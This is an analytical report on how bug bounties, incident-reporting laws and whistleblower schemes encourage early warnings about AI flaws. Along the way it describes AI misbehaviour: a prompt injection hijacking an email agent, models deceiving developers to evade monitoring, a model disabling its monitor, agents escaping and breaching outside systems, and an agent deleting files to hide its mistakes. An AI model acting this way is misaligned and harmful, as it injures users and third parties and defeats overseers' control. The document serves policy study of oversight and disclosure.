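Most bounties rely on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder immediately tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes later. The delay before publication is called an embargo, and in ordinary software it often lasts about 90 days. Dana risks losing the bounty if she tells the company too late or the public too soon.

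An embargo protects users if Dana is the only person who knows about the flaw, because publishing it would teach attackers how to steal email. If attackers are already using the flaw, users who haven't been told about it can't protect themselves, for example by turning the agent off. A fixed deadline helps, since a company that knows Dana will publish on day 90 has a reason to fix the flaw by then. Without a deadline, a company can pay her and leave the flaw in place.

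AI adds a difficulty because one attack often works on several companies' models. If whoever finds the attack tells only one company, the others stay exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. It follows a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how poorly the existing channels for reporting AI flaws fit together.

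The new study compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many AI researchers did not know that the companies' reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while a form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that helps catalogue security flaws, had 53. Only two systems asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said this was critical for deciding which to deal with first.

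FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form for reporting any kind of AI flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. It has six required questions and up to 30 in all. The finder fills it in once and can send the report to several developers, security organisations and databases. This could save someone in Dana's position days of work, and it removes the need to guess which companies a flaw affects. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their comments led to changes. But Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether people report more flaws, or report them sooner, when they use it. FLARE-AI also doesn't pay anyone, so a researcher who wants a bounty still has to satisfy each company's rules.

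### What AI companies pay for

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded unsafe behaviour by its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI accepted reports about them through a separate form but did not pay for them.

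OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as security faults. It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade its account controls. Its top payment was $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn, while the security bounty's was then $100,000. Dana's flaw would qualify if her hidden text hijacked the agent at least half the time.

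The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse, but OpenAI pays for some of them in private campaigns. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares these arrangements with those of Anthropic and Google. The table combines the post's figures with those from Pogorelec and Quinn.

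| Bounty | What it pays for | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security faults | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology campaign | A single jailbreak that gets answers to all five test questions on biological risk | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | New jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 |
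| Google, AI products | Rogue actions, leaks of users' data, theft of a model and similar faults | $20,000 |

Anthropic also has an ordinary security bounty. Its jailbreak bounties have grown from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in 2026. They are the clearest example of a company paying outsiders for signs of a dangerous capability, since a successful jailbreak reveals what the model can do as well as how weak its safeguards are. But Anthropic chooses the participants and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI does in its biology campaign. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, though it does pay for reports of attacks that make one of its AI products take a harmful action.

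According to the Forum post, OpenAI's safety bounty has paid for only six reports since it began in July 2025. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post favours the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that few people may have known about the bounty or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted and rejected.

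Many other AI companies have no bounty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the flaw-reporting policies of 264 AI companies drawn from the product lists of the research firm Gartner. It found that 40% offered money and 36% had no public channel for reports, not even an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

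Policies that mentioned AI usually accepted familiar kinds of security flaw. All nine that discussed unauthorised access to data counted it as a valid flaw, but only three of the 11 that discussed jailbreaks accepted them. Companies that excluded AI flaws often argued that the behaviour was expected, that nobody had shown it caused harm, or that they couldn't reproduce it reliably. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that a complete fix might be impossible. Most companies that published rewards for AI flaws paid the same as for ordinary ones.

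Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of these, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The policies also lagged behind research. Academics published the first attack for copying a model through its answers in 2016, but no company said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The true delay may be shorter, since a company can accept reports of a flaw that its policy doesn't mention. The coding company Cursor, for example, has fixed prompt injections even though its policy didn't mention AI.

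### Can misalignment be a payable bug?

A company can pay for a report of a security fault without much argument because it can test the attack, repair the software and test it again. Misalignment is harder to define. A tester can make a model threaten blackmail by asking it to play a villain, but this is weak evidence of what the model would do unprompted. Testers will spend their time writing dramatic prompts if a company pays for every alarming transcript, but the warning will come too late if the company pays only for proven harm.

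OpenAI's safety bounty pays for reports of harmful actions by its agents when the reports show "plausible and material harm". A report that an agent deleted a user's files to hide its mistakes could qualify, but a report that a model merely behaved better whenever it noticed a test probably would not.

Bounty rules can also exclude rare behaviour. The Forum post objects to OpenAI's 50% rule because a terrorist needs a jailbreak to work only once. The rule applies to hijacked agents, but any similar reproducibility requirement would exclude many signs of misalignment. If a model tried to deceive its user in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester might never reproduce it, yet a product with ten million conversations a day would have 1,000 cases daily. Bounty rules could instead accept a single well-documented case and have the company search its own records for others, which an outsider can't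 do.

In a report written in the first half of 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities made a case for trying safety bounties. It agreed that AI flaws are harder to fix quickly than software flaws and expected safety bounties to be less successful for that reason. But it argued that a finding can be valuable without a fix. Many reports of the same type show a company which weaknesses are common, and a striking example can persuade policymakers to take a danger seriously. A developer that can't repair a model can still restrict it or delay the next one. Rethink Priorities thought bounties might also identify people who are good at testing AI.

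In 2022, OpenAI ran a ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit for its models. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries taught OpenAI's researchers anything important, although some gave further examples of known problems. The researcher blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of one problem. The prizes were also very small by the standards of security bounties, so the contest is weak evidence about what a large, well-designed bounty would find.

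Rethink Priorities suggested three designs:

- An independent organisation or a government sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and pays members of the public up to $1 million for showing that a released model crosses one.
- An AI company invites the public to report any problem with a released model, and a panel of experts awards prizes of up to $10,000.
- Testers who have earned a company's trust get access to private systems, possibly before release, and can win up to $100,000.

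It preferred the independent thresholds and estimated that a well-funded trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months of staff time. Public contests of this kind can't begin until a model is released. Giving trusted testers earlier access would avoid that delay but bring back the problem of who controls publication.

Rethink Priorities itself warned that bounties could keep examples of AI danger from the public. Many people already post jailbreaks on social media for free. If a company pays them to sign a confidentiality agreement, it may learn about a flaw sooner, but the public may find out later or never. The independent design avoids much of this problem by publishing every finding that is safe to publish. Another risk is that, as models improve, testers trying to win a prize could produce something dangerous, such as a working plan for a biological weapon. Rethink Priorities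 recommended reviewing that risk every year and stopping the bounties if it became too great.

A prize for crossing a threshold also gives testers a reason to delay reporting. If the prize requires a model to complete all five steps of a cyberattack without help, a tester who gets it through four earns nothing by reporting that and would rather keep trying for the fifth. Paying a smaller amount for each step would lead testers to report the first sign earlier, and anyone who later completed the attack could still earn the rest of the prize.

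## Do incident-reporting rules produce warnings before harm is done?

A company that learns of a dangerous flaw in its model, whether from a bounty hunter or from its own tests, can often choose whether to tell anyone else. Incident-reporting rules limit that choice, but most of the duties that US states and the EU had adopted by late 2026 apply only after someone has died, been injured or lost a great deal of property. Only a few provisions could produce a warning before such harm occurs.

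Whether a rule speeds up a report depends on what the company must report, what event triggers the deadline, and what the company gains or loses by reporting promptly or late.

### What California, the EU and New York require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and it makes them report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

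- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
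- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these, deception, can happen before anyone is hurt. If foreign spies stole a model's weights, the company would not have to report the theft under this law until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. If a model broke into a hospital's computers and copied a million patient records, the company probably wouldn't have to report that either, unless the model had also deceived its developer. The deception category covers a serious sign of misalignment, but the developer has to judge whether the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk.

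A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule also covers only critical safety incidents, so it excludes a danger that is hours away and has not yet hurt anyone, unless the deception category applies.

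A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller developers must also report, but the law sets no such penalty for them. A report is exempt from the state's public records law whether it arrives on the second day or the fifteenth, so a company gains no legal benefit from reporting before the deadline.

An earlier version of the bill was stronger. Lawmakers responded to opposition by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

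The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The act defines a serious incident by its results, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

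The Commission's July 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights and cases in which the model copies out its own weights. A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. This period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. While the problem continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission issued a standard form in November 2025.

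New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but define an incident in essentially the same way as California. They found that no escape by an AI agent so far had clearly met that definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's law in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

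The version New York's legislature had passed six months earlier came closer to an early-warning rule. Its reporting period began once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. It also counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

| | California | EU | New York (from 2027) |
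|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage, plus some deception by models | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Essentially the same as California |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Under the code, becoming aware of the model's involvement | Determining that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary |
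| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### How a deadline can reward not looking

If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never discovers the incident can't miss the deadline. Suppose one of a company's models has secretly switched off a monitor, and the company could discover this by searching its records. Finding the problem now would save $5 million in later repairs, but reporting it would cost $20 million in lost sales and staff time. If the company doesn't search, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out anyway and the company has to report it at the same cost.

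Searching therefore costs the company $15 million overall, while not searching costs an average of $4 million. A fine for failing to report doesn't change the comparison, because a company that knows nothing has broken no deadline. A fine of $F$ million for incidents that the company ought to have found would change it if

$$0.2\,(20 + F) > 15,$$

so the fine would have to be more than $55 million. California's maximum is $1 million. The EU could fine a company with revenue of $10 billion up to $300 million, but under the code the clock still waits for the company to become aware of the incident.

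Lowering the cost of reporting works better in this example. If a confidential first report cost the company $3 million instead of $20 million, searching would leave it $2 million better off, even if nobody else would ever have found the problem. Companies also have other reasons to search, including their customers' trust and their staff's fear of an accident. Still, a reporting rule adds to the cost of finding a problem unless it also requires a search or protects those who report.

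A reporting deadline that runs from when a company "determines" something has a related weakness, since the company can delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a government portal for health insurance statistics, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

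The EU code lets companies report in stages, which removes one excuse for this kind of delay. A company can say on day five that its model seems to have entered somebody's network and explain how a month later. California also lets a developer amend its first report. Staging makes an early report less risky for the company, since it doesn't have to stand by every detail, and gives any other victims more time to check their systems.

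Another duty in SB 53 applies even when no incident has occurred, and it comes closest of any provision in the three laws to requiring an early warning. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The state could learn of an alarming test result this way months before anyone outside the company used the model.

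But a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess risks from internal use, and penalising them if they don't follow it. The company writes the framework, though, so it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess those risks. A three-month schedule is also slow when a model can go from a training run to wide internal use in weeks. The summaries are confidential, so forecasters and other companies may learn nothing from them.

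### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has dealt with the fear of reporting for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

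The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports and returns a dated slip to each pilot as proof of filing.

A pilot who filed within ten days can show the slip if the FAA later learns of the violation from another source. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The ten days run from the violation, or from when the pilot became aware of it or should have. Because of the words "should have", a pilot can't extend the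 deadline by avoiding the facts, which addresses the problem in the previous example.

This rewards speed and works like free insurance. Suppose a pilot flew at the wrong altitude, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in pay. Filing within ten days is then worth $1,000 for perhaps half an hour of work, but filing later is worth nothing. Since the pilot loses almost nothing by filing, even someone who is fairly sure that nobody noticed has a reason to do it.

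NASA has received about two million reports since 1976, and in recent years usually more than 100,000 a year. It has used them to send alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and faulty equipment. The number of reports doesn't measure how much safer the system has made flying. NASA also cautions that the number of reports about a problem doesn't measure how common the problem is, because people choose what to report.

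Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept the reports confidential, and protected people from punishment for most mistakes that they reported within 72 hours. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group called the Global Aviation Information Network, says that reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year of the new rules. The increase is too large to be explained by more mistakes alone, so most of these events had presumably gone unreported before. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

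Some of this would be difficult to copy in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name hides who filed a report, but a report about a frontier model could come from only a handful of companies. Protecting individual pilots also doesn't settle how to treat their employers. The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid a fine if they disclose an inadvertent violation as soon as they detect it and fix the cause. They generally have to disclose it before the FAA learns of it by other means, so they have a reason to hurry even without a fixed deadline.

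*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends testing safe harbours of this kind to encourage candid, early reports. A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a report against the person or company that makes it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) goes further by suggesting that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. A company that stopped reporting could lose the remaining money even if the regulator couldn't prove that a particular incident took place, though someone would still have to judge what counts as good faith.

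### Countries that report outbreaks

A government that announces a disease outbreak gives other countries time to protect themselves, but they may respond by refusing its exports and visitors. By common estimates, Peru lost about $770 million from its 1991 cholera epidemic, and India lost nearly $2 billion from a 1994 plague outbreak. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and the government promptly told the World Health Organization (WHO). Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa.

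Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled a country that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and must decide whether to tell its trading partners. The partners then decide how severely to restrict trade. Reporting may also bring medical help.

Suppose a country that reports an outbreak would lose 10 from bans and gain 3 from foreign help, a net loss of 7. If its partners take silence to mean there is no outbreak, the country will be tempted to say nothing. But if they also restrict trade with countries whose silence they distrust, and the country would lose 5 as a result, reporting is only 2 worse than silence. Doubling the value of the help to 6 would then make reporting the better choice. Malani and Laxminarayan conclude that sanctions don't always discourage reporting, because those based on fear of an undetected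 outbreak make silence less attractive relative to reporting.

They also found that better tests may not lead to more disclosure. If partners take a positive result to mean a 30% chance of an outbreak, they might impose bans costing 6. If a more accurate test raises their estimate to 90%, the bans might cost 18, and the government has more reason to hide the result. An AI company with excellent tests could have the same incentive, because a regulator would find its alarming result harder to dismiss than a competitor's vague one.

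Informal sources, such as doctors' messages and local news, are less likely to have this effect in their model, because the government doesn't control them and they make it less likely that silence will keep the outbreak secret. Outside assessors, breached companies and users play a similar role for AI. In the earlier example of the hidden monitor failure, raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 80% would make searching cheaper than not searching, even without a fine.

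The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these reports, can require a government to report an outbreak before many people have died. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria, which are that it has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. The WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from unofficial sources, but it can't fine a country for hiding an outbreak.

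Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010) found in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* that the median delay between the start of an outbreak and its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The delay before the public heard of it fell from 40 days to 19. The improvement can't all be due to the current International Health Regulations, because they took effect only in 2007 and online disease monitoring spread over the same years.

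California could borrow this kind of threshold. A company might have to report an incident, even if nobody had been hurt, when at least two of these were true: the model behaved unexpectedly, it got past a safeguard, it reached somebody else's systems, or other companies' models were likely to do the same.

### Reporting a capability before any incident

Any incident-reporting rule applies only after something goes wrong. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) instead proposed reporting a model's dangerous abilities as soon as someone finds them. A dual-use ability can serve attack or defence, such as finding flaws in software. The proposal adapts coordinated disclosure, described in the section on bug bounties, to capabilities that engineers can't simply patch.

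Under this scheme, a finder, such as an AI company or an independent researcher, sends evidence of a capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders, mainly government agencies responsible for particular dangers. The defenders investigate and respond, ideally before the public hears of the capability. Some finders would be legally required to report, while others could do so voluntarily.

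O'Brien and colleagues imagine two cases in which defenders start work before anything goes wrong. In the first, a company finds before release that its model is very good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers then use the same ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the second, improvements to an open-source biological design tool meaningfully help anyone designing pathogens, and governments track the tool's progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

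The paper acknowledges that current definitions of a dangerous capability are too vague, and many of the experts interviewed for it independently said the same. Under vague definitions, companies may report almost everything because they fear a penalty for silence, or too little because they fear a report will fall outside the law's protection. The paper also assumes that tests for these capabilities exist and will improve.

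That assumption matters because a duty to report capabilities, like a duty to report incidents, can discourage companies from looking for what they would have to report. If an alarming test result could delay a profitable release, a company benefits from running a test that is unlikely to produce one. The proposal recommends funding the US AI Safety Institute so that agencies can run tests themselves or take part in the companies' tests. This would help because a company would have less control over whether anybody finds the capability.

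The US government did not build the proposed system, which relied partly on strengthening a reporting duty in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law in late 2026 clearly required companies to report even a breakout by an AI agent, which is easier to define than a capability.

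Companies have voluntarily adopted parts of the idea. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI developers to share information about capabilities of concern, but it is unclear how they use it. The institute found a commitment about notifying governments in Google DeepMind's safety framework, but no published framework for reporting serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, accepts in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that timely information has to reach the people who can act on it.

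Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an early chance to fix their software, looks much like O'Brien and colleagues' first example. It shows that a company can warn defenders early without a legal duty to do so, but much then depends on the company. Anthropic chose when to start and whom to include, and another developer with the same test results could have said nothing.

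### How broad should the duty be?

The main argument for a broader reporting duty is that existing rules have missed incidents. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI companies themselves, even though several places already had reporting rules. California officials said that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. GovAI recommends covering near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on which records developers must keep. Without such records, an investigator may not be able to tell when a company first had the evidence.

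EU law is less clear about which incidents must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure that the intrusion was reportable, because it caused no death, injury or serious property damage of the kind the act describes. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

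This uncertainty encourages companies to wait. A company's lawyers can take weeks to decide whether a breach was "serious", and a company that reports a doubtful case may invite questions that a rival avoids by staying silent. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. That scrutiny may well be justified, but companies will compare it with what happens to those that don't report.

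*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats incident reporting as a way for governments to avoid two risks: they may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, and they may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. The report calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how that information is sorted among the choices that will shape the law for years. The need to avoid both risks is a good argument for reporting near misses, which provide evidence before a disaster happens.

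California may move in that direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November to expand incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and SB 53's definitions remain in force for now.

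OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, also wants it to cover models in training and evaluation. The company proposes defining a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The word "could" means the definition would include some near misses, but it concerns only harm to outsiders, so it would not include a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring. Such sabotage might be an earlier and more important warning sign.

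Critics of broad reporting duties worry that officials will receive more reports than they can read. If a company runs ten million tests a month and models try to leave their test environment in one out of a thousand, a rule covering every attempt would produce 10,000 reports a month. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also considers how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. For instance, a company could report within days each escape that reaches somebody else's computers, and send only monthly totals for failed attempts.

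Protecting trade secrets is a more reasonable argument against publishing incident reports than against submitting them. SB 53 already keeps these reports out of public records and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. But other developers may then not learn about a flaw that their own models share. GovAI therefore wants regulators to make sure the whole industry learns from incidents. Regulators could do this by describing the failure without naming the company.

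Liability is harder, because a frank early report can become evidence in a lawsuit. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That doesn't stop a victim from suing over the facts in the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends a safe harbour from legal liability arising from the report itself. A broad safe harbour could let a careless company avoid compensating the people it harmed. A narrower one would stop regulators and courts from using a prompt first report against the company, but victims could still prove their case from other records.

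The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which favors light rules, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to avoid a long list of specific incidents, which would soon be out of date, but a much weaker objection to requiring companies to report when a model gets past a safeguard, since regulators wouldn't have to predict how the model would do it.

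## Do whistleblower schemes favour speaking early or waiting for proof?

If a company keeps quiet about a danger in its own model, an employee who knows about it can go to the authorities on their own. The law can help by protecting the employee from punishment or by offering an award. The employee can qualify for protection with a reasonable belief that something is wrong, but receives an award only if the authority wins its case, often years later. An early, uncertain warning is therefore more likely to earn protection than an award.

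Protecting whistleblowers makes them less likely to wait for a colleague to take the risk. Awards can encourage people to speak early or to wait, depending largely on how they treat the first person to come forward and how the payment changes while the wrongdoing continues.

### How existing schemes treat the first to speak

The False Claims Act, a US law from the Civil War, lets private citizens sue companies that cheat the federal government. The person who sues receives 15 to 25% of what the government recovers if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30% if it doesn't. Under the first-to-file rule, nobody else can bring a suit based on the same facts while the first is pending, so a second insider who reports the same fraud usually gets nothing.

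The rule that the first suit blocks later ones rewards speed, but a judge will dismiss a suit that doesn't describe the fraud in enough detail. Appeal courts disagree about whether a suit with too little detail still blocks later ones. The federal appeal court in Washington has held that it can, which gives an insider there more reason to file early. The court that covers Ohio and three other states has held that it can't, so an insider there can more safely collect documents first.

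The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects when an original tip leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. It can reduce the share if the tipster delayed unreasonably. In November 2015, it paid about $325,000 to a former employee of an investment firm who reported a fraud only after leaving, and said the award could have been higher without the delay. If an employee tells their own company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had received it on the date of the internal report.

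Another SEC rule rewards waiting. Compliance officers and internal auditors generally qualify for an award only if they wait 120 days after telling their superiors before going to the SEC, unless they have reason to think that investors would suffer substantial harm in the meantime. The nearest equivalents in an AI company are its safety testers, who see the first signs of a problem. A scheme that copied this rule could pay them to withhold those signs from the authorities for four months.

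Cartel leniency rewards companies that confess early. Price-fixing is a crime in the US, and under a Justice Department policy revised in 1993, the first cartel member to confess can escape prosecution, while later ones can hope only for a lighter penalty. Since April 2022, a company must also report promptly after discovering the offence to qualify. A company without full proof can reserve its place with a brief outline, called a marker, and then has a short period, often 30 days, to complete its evidence. This stops a better-prepared rival from taking its place while it does so.

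Suppose each member of a cartel earns $20 million a year from it and would pay a $100 million fine if another member confessed first. Staying silent for another year is worthwhile only if the chance of another member confessing that year is below 20%, so one nervous member can lead the others to rush to confess. But if only one AI company knows that its model is dangerous, no rival can confess first, so copying cartel leniency would do little to hurry that company.

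### When the award grows with the harm

Suppose an insider would receive 20% of a penalty that would be $10 million today and grows by 40% a year while the fraud continues. Reporting now is worth $2 million, and reporting in a year is worth $2.8 million. If $p$ is the chance that somebody else reports first and takes the whole award, waiting pays as long as

$$(1-p) \times 2.8 > 2,$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 29%.

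A year's delay can also bring stronger proof. Suppose the insider's present evidence gives the authorities a 50% chance of winning, and another year of collecting documents would raise this to 80%. Reporting now is worth $1 million on average, and reporting in a year is worth $2.24 million if nobody else reports first. Waiting has the higher expected reward unless the chance of somebody else reporting first is above 55%.

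An authority can counter this by reducing the award when a whistleblower delays. The last two rows of the table show the effect of halving the share to 10% after a year.

| | Report now | Report in a year | Reporting now pays if the chance of a rival is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain win, no cut for delay | $2.0 million | $2.8 million | 29% |
| Proof improves, no cut for delay | $1.0 million | $2.24 million | 55% |
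| Certain win, share halved for delay | $2.0 million | $1.4 million | 0% |
| Proof improves, share halved for delay | $1.0 million | $1.12 million | 11% |

Halving the share more than cancels the gain from waiting when the evidence is already complete, but it does not quite offset the value of better proof. The insider in this example earns more by waiting simply because the victims lose more, whereas a bounty hunter who waits usually hopes to find a second flaw. These figures leave out the risk that the employer notices the insider copying documents, which makes waiting less attractive and may also give the employer a legitimate reason to fire the insider.

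### What studies of awards and retaliation have found

Awards seem to bring in more reports. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The government pays many health care bills, and the False Claims Act often applies there. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap.

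Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They used appeals court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers in different parts of the US could expect to earn under the False Claims Act. When the expected reward was higher, insiders filed more suits, the Justice Department spent longer investigating them, and the department joined or the company settled in a larger share of cases. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

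In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more complaints about unsafe workplaces when US states raised unemployment benefits. The workers weren't paid for complaining, but the higher benefits made losing their jobs less costly, which is also an aim of whistleblower protection.

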